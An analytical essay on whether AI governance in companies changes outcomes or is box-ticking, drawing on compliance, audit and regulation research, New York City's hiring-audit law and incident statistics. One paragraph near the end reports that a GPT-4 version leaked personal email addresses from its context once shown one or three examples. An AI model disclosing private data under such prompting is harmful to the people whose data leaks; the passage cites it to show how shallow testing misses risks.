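The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what counted as compliance. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and other employers copied them. Edelman found that companies are likely to respond this way when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced, according to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a summary of her research by the podcast Talking About Organizations.

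Edelman called such structures symbolic because they signal attention to the law, whether or not they change how a company treats people. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes employers that appointed compliance officers but gave them no real authority. It also analyses a representative sample of federal court opinions from the Act's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the existence of such structures as a sign of fairness without examining whether they worked. Judges may have done this more readily when the employer already had a strong case, so the structures were not necessarily why employers won.

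If courts treated AI the same way, a lender could defend its credit model by pointing to its AI committee, even if the committee had never seen a test result. That would give other lenders a reason to set up similar committees, but not a reason to pay for tests.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't check directly whether an organisation does its work well, so they check its system of controls instead. The organisation then puts effort into being easy to audit. An auditor at the boiler maker can confirm in an afternoon that all 120 use cases have a completed form, but needs weeks to find out how often the refund agent is wrong. If only the forms affect the audit result, managers will work on the forms rather than on reducing the agent's errors.

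The AI Act has some of the features Edelman described. Article 26 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have authority but doesn't say how much, and most of a deployer's duties concern procedures. Nobody can enforce the article before December 2027.

In a review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, Hetzler (2018) notes that she accepts that symbolic structures sometimes work, but objects that her theory doesn't explain when. Krieger and colleagues offer part of an answer by citing Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Employers that had concrete goals and had to answer for them promoted more women and minorities to management. Diversity training and networking programmes did little, and some did harm. By analogy, a board that requires someone on duty to be able to stop an AI agent within an hour will probably achieve more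 than one that requires 90 per cent of staff to complete AI training.

### Staff who change decisions

The more optimistic view comes largely from research on privacy. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies. The officers described a shift from formalities, such as notices and consent boxes, towards preventing uses of data that customers would not expect, even though critics considered US privacy law incomplete and confusing.

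Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the shift to several pressures. The Federal Trade Commission had become an active privacy regulator, campaigners and the press publicised abuses, and privacy officers had formed a profession. A privacy officer could therefore tell a product manager that a design might lead to an investigation or a scandal, which is more persuasive than citing company policy. If this explanation is right, internal staff have influence partly because people outside the company are watching.

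The interviews are weak evidence about ordinary companies because Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders, and those officers were describing their own success. Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Solove in an interview that, for a later book, they also spoke to engineers, regulators and other privacy staff, and extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the UK.

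Waldman (2017), in *Designing Without Privacy*, accepts that strong privacy officers push their companies to take privacy seriously, but argues that they can't make it part of a company's daily routines on their own. The boiler maker has the same problem if its head of AI governance writes a good policy but the engineer who configures the refund agent never reads it.

At AstraZeneca, business areas hurried to set up procedures before an audit, and both sides can explain why. Bamberger and Mulligan would expect outside scrutiny to strengthen the people who wanted better procedures, while Power would expect the business areas to build whatever the auditors were going to look at. Deciding between the two explanations would have required checking whether any AI system changed afterwards.

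### Surveys that link governance to results

Surveys are the most common evidence on AI governance and the weakest. In the IAPP and Credo AI's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance and 52 per cent were confident they could comply with the AI Act. The survey did not measure errors or losses, and a company can be confident either because its controls are good or because it hasn't tested them.

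The accounting firm EY came closer to measuring results in its October 2025 *Responsible AI Pulse* survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries. Ninety-nine per cent said their companies had suffered financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64 per cent reported losses of more than $1 million. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34 per cent more likely to report better revenue growth and 65 per cent more likely to report better cost savings. EY sells advice on AI governance, and the same executives reported both the controls and the results.

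The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. It was sponsored by IBM, which sells security and governance software. In 13 per cent of the organisations (about 78), attackers had breached an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those (about 76) lacked proper access controls for AI. The study had no comparison group of organisations without a breach. If 95 per cent of those also lacked the controls, the missing controls would explain very little about why the breaches happened.

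Well-run companies may have both better governance and fewer incidents. Suppose half of all companies are well run. Of these, 80 per cent have an AI committee and 10 per cent have a serious AI incident in a given year. Of the badly run half, 20 per cent have a committee and 30 per cent have an incident. Even if the committees make no difference, a survey would find incidents at 14 per cent of companies with a committee and 26 per cent of those without one.

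Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar size, industry and profitability. But they can't easily measure how careful a company's managers are, which probably matters most.

### Inside a certified startup

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied what happened when developers at a startup had to deal with the AI Act's requirements themselves. The startup makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also its AI governance officer. The company was already certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Its products were outside the Act's high-risk class, but its managers wanted to prepare for stricter duties.

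The researchers condensed the relevant articles, which mostly set out providers' duties, into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight employees met for 90 minutes. They compared the requirements with their current work, suggested ways to meet them, and ranked the suggestions by impact and effort. The researchers then tracked what the company did over the next eight weeks.

The employees responded to the requirements in different ways:

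- They welcomed **logging**, because they already wanted a tool to find out what had gone wrong when a customer reported an error. The company installed one that served both purposes.
- They found that the product already met the requirement for **telling users that they are dealing with AI**, so they only had to document it.
- They saw **technical documentation and formal risk management** as a lot of work for little benefit. Asked what the documentation was good for apart from compliance, developers called its value "negligible".

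Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos attribute this pattern to who benefits from a requirement. Employees took requirements seriously when they helped users or the employees themselves, but saw those that mainly helped auditors and regulators as box-ticking. The researchers conclude that governance staff should explain how a requirement improves the product. Some employees changed their minds about governance in the workshop, and one came to see it as "less like a necessary evil".

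The results are less encouraging as evidence that the law changed what the team did. The developers wanted a logging tool anyway, and the product already identified itself as AI. The team resented most of the requirements that meant doing something it would not otherwise have done. The workshop may still have brought the logging tool forward or improved it, but the study can't show by how much because it had no similar team without a workshop for comparison.

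The study also didn't measure errors or harm. Seven of the eight participants still agreed after the workshop that governance competes with product quality for time and money. They were answering a colleague whose job was governance, although an outside researcher helped run the session. The company was also unusually willing, and a team with no certificate and a hostile manager might have reacted worse.

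The company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but before the workshop its AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely read. The certified procedures had not made developers aware of what the Act requires of each system.

The startup builds AI, so its experience applies only partly to companies that buy it. At the boiler maker, customer service will probably want good logs of the refund agent, because the logs make complaints easier to answer. The fundamental-rights assessment for the credit model mainly protects applicants, and the lending department never hears from most of the people it refuses. If Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos are right, the assessment is more likely than the logging to become box-ticking, even though it may matter more.

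### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city doesn't require employers to reach any particular ratio.

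In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The employers tended to hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample represents professional jobs better than warehouse or shop jobs.

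Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the missing reports don't prove that they broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt.

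Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews for a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help an applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day for each violation, so the employers with the worst results had the strongest reason not to publish.

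For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Missing data also made the results unreliable. Suppose an audit counts 500 men, of whom 250 advance, and 500 women, of whom 210 advance. The women's rate is 0.84 times the men's. If another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women of whom 40 advanced, the true ratio would be 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that counting the missing applicants could often change whether the result was a pass or a fail.

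The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the auditors phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their test calls never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended improvements.

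This is roughly what Edelman's research would predict for a law with an unclear scope, a procedural duty and weak enforcement. It doesn't show that bias audits are useless. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though applicants gain from this only if the recruiters are fairer than the software. Nobody knows whether discrimination rose or fell. The city will study how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

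Outside audits can produce some change even where they don't solve the problem. The Comptroller also criticised New York City's control of its own AI in 2023. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up this year found progress, but still no complete inventory and no consistent standards across agencies.

### Pollution plans, safety inspections and surgical checklists

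Researchers in other fields have better evidence on whether compulsory procedures work, because they could compare organisations that had to follow them with similar ones that did not.

Several American states required factories to draw up plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Economists call this management-based regulation. Bennear (2007) explains in *Are management-based regulations effective?* that the government leaves both the result and the method to the company. The AI Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights works in a similar way. Bennear found that plants under the state laws cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at the source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states introduced their programmes, also found effects on releases.

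These results are the best support for the optimistic view, but they depend on conditions that AI governance mostly lacks. Factories had to report their releases, by weight, to a public register, so managers and neighbours could see whether a plan had worked. Companies don't report wrongly refused refunds or loans to any comparable register. A plant that wastes less solvent also saves money, while a lender that finds its model unfair to some applicants may save nothing by correcting it. Also, states that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to adjust for.

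*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) had a stronger design. It compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, relative to the comparison group. Because the choice was random, the difference is unlikely to be due to the inspected workplaces being better managed.

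The inspectors came from outside, however, and could impose fines. The study is therefore better evidence for bank examiners and market surveillance authorities than for a company's own AI committee. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but has to run tests to find that a credit model is wrong about part-time workers. Inspecting AI could therefore have a smaller effect than the study found, or a larger one if nobody has yet fixed the obvious faults.

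A procedure that works in a trial may do less when it is adopted widely, as surgical checklists did in hospitals. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. The Canadian province of Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to use such checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death rates at 101 of them before and after they adopted the checklists. The hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had less to gain. Some surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist was meant to prompt.

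### Why one company can't tell

The boiler maker might count its own incidents in the hope of learning whether governance reduces harm. A larger company with 200 AI systems might have ten incidents in the year before it sets up its governance function and five in the year after. Its chief executive might then tell the board that governance has halved the number of incidents.

If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the difference between two yearly counts is about the square root of their sum. Here that is √15, or about 3.9, so the fall of 5 is only about 1.3 standard errors. Statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance. If nothing had changed and the 15 incidents had fallen into the two years at random, the second year would have had five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

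More years of data would help, but if the function cut the average from ten incidents a year to five, the company would need nearly five years of data from both before and after it was introduced to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By then it would have replaced most of the 200 systems. If governance reduced incidents by 9.4 per cent, as the Californian inspections did with injuries, the company would have about one fewer a year, a difference too small for it to detect.

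The count of reported incidents is also misleading in ways that more data won't fix. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first year and staff noticed half of them. The new function cuts the true number to 12, but also teaches staff to notice 90 per cent. The reported count rises from ten to about 11, although harm has fallen by 40 per cent. Pollution researchers have the same difficulty. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring can raise or lower the releases that factories report, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

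Timing can also make a governance function look more effective than it is. Companies often set one up after an unusually bad year. If a company averages seven incidents a year and had ten in the bad year, the following year will probably be better whatever the company does.

### A study that could tell

A convincing study would need many companies and a fair comparison. An industry association or a regulator could recruit 140 companies willing to adopt the same controls, such as planting errors to check whether human reviewers catch them and testing a way to stop every AI agent. A lottery would pick half to start now, and the rest would start a year later. Because chance would decide who goes first, the well-run companies would be spread across both groups.

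The study would need many companies because their incident counts differ so much. If companies averaged ten incidents a year, with a standard deviation between companies of five, the study would need about 70 in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent reduction. Comparing each company with its own record from the year before could reduce that number.

An outside team could recheck 500 randomly chosen decisions at each company, such as refunds or loan refusals, without knowing which group the company was in. This would be more reliable than the companies' own incident counts, since the early starters would get better at finding incidents. The team should also record how long projects waited for approval and how many staff used unapproved tools. A study of this size could detect a drop in wrong refunds, but it would be too small to detect a drop in deaths from rare disasters.

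Without a lottery, researchers could compare products that the law treats differently. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover AI that sets individual prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance. If the rules work, errors and complaints should fall more in life and health insurance than in car insurance. Researchers would need to start collecting data before the rules apply. The comparison would be imperfect, because many insurers sell both kinds of insurance and may apply the same controls to all their products. Insurers that prepare early will also make the measured effect smaller.

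### Signs of box-ticking

A board can't wait for such a study, but it can check whether its governance function is just box-ticking, which means completing procedures that change no decision, system or outcome. The board should ask for examples of what the function has changed.

| What to look at | Governance is probably working | It may be box-ticking |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Some refused, and others approved with a lower limit or less access | All approved as submitted, after edits to the form |
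| Risk tiers | Reviewers move uses up as well as down | Owners' first ratings always stand |
| Incidents | Staff find most of them before customers do | Customers, journalists or regulators find them |
| Stops | Staff have stopped a live system, including for a false alarm | Nobody has ever used the stop outside a drill |

None of these signs is reliable alone. A function may refuse nothing because managers ask its advice early and drop their bad ideas before submitting them. It should keep a short record of that advice, or its best work will go unseen. A high refusal rate may only mean that the reviewers are timid. Once managers know that the board counts refusals, they can submit a few proposals that they know the committee will reject.

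The most telling example is a governance decision that delayed revenue or annoyed an important executive. The board could ask for one such case from the past year, and ask what happened to the person who raised the objection. If nobody can think of one, the governance function has either been lucky or avoided every real dispute.

An auditor can also test the conditions of approval rather than read them. If the approval requires a signature for refunds above €200, the auditor can try to put through a €250 refund without one. At the student lender Earnest, anyone who had asked to see the last three fair-lending certificates would have learned within a day that the compliance officer had never received any.

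Long lists of risks deserve similar suspicion. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist, and that almost none of them explains how to test a system for the risks it names. The three researchers work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, so they have a commercial interest in this claim. But their example shows how a company can test for a risk and still miss it. It uses published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4 that had personal email addresses in its context. The model revealed none of them when simply asked. After one example of a model giving such an address away, it revealed them in 51 per cent of trials, and after three examples in 84 per cent. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully record that it had tested the model for leaks and found none.

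### What governance costs

A function that prevents some harm can still cause more than it prevents if it delays useful systems. Suppose the boiler maker's new weld camera would catch two dangerous welds a month that the pressure test misses. If the company reviews the camera in one month, two unsafe boilers reach customers in the meantime. If the camera first waits five months in a queue, 12 do. The review takes 80 hours of work in both cases, so the function should report how long projects wait as well as how many hours it spends on them. It should also move safety improvements to the front of the queue.

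Companies rarely publish figures on such delays, and nobody can name the household that a delayed camera would have protected. A refund agent that overpays a customer, by contrast, produces an incident report. Managers will therefore tend to give too much weight to the harm AI causes and too little to the harm it could prevent.

Slow approval also drives staff to shadow AI. Suppose 100 employees want a drafting tool, and each one who uses a private account has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking something serious. With an approved tool, the chance is 0.5 per cent. If the company approves a tool promptly and all 100 use it, the company can expect 0.5 serious leaks a year. If approval takes a year and 40 employees use private accounts in the meantime, it can expect 0.8. In this example, the delay increases expected leaks if more than 25 employees use private accounts.

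IBM's breach study found that organisations with a lot of shadow AI had breach costs about $670,000 higher than those with little or none. The comparison has the same weakness as the other surveys, since companies that can't control their staff's software may be bad at security in general. A company can get better evidence about its own staff by using network logs to count the employees using unapproved tools before it tightens a rule, and again three months later. If the number has doubled, the stricter rule has probably moved some of the risk to places where the governance function can't see it.
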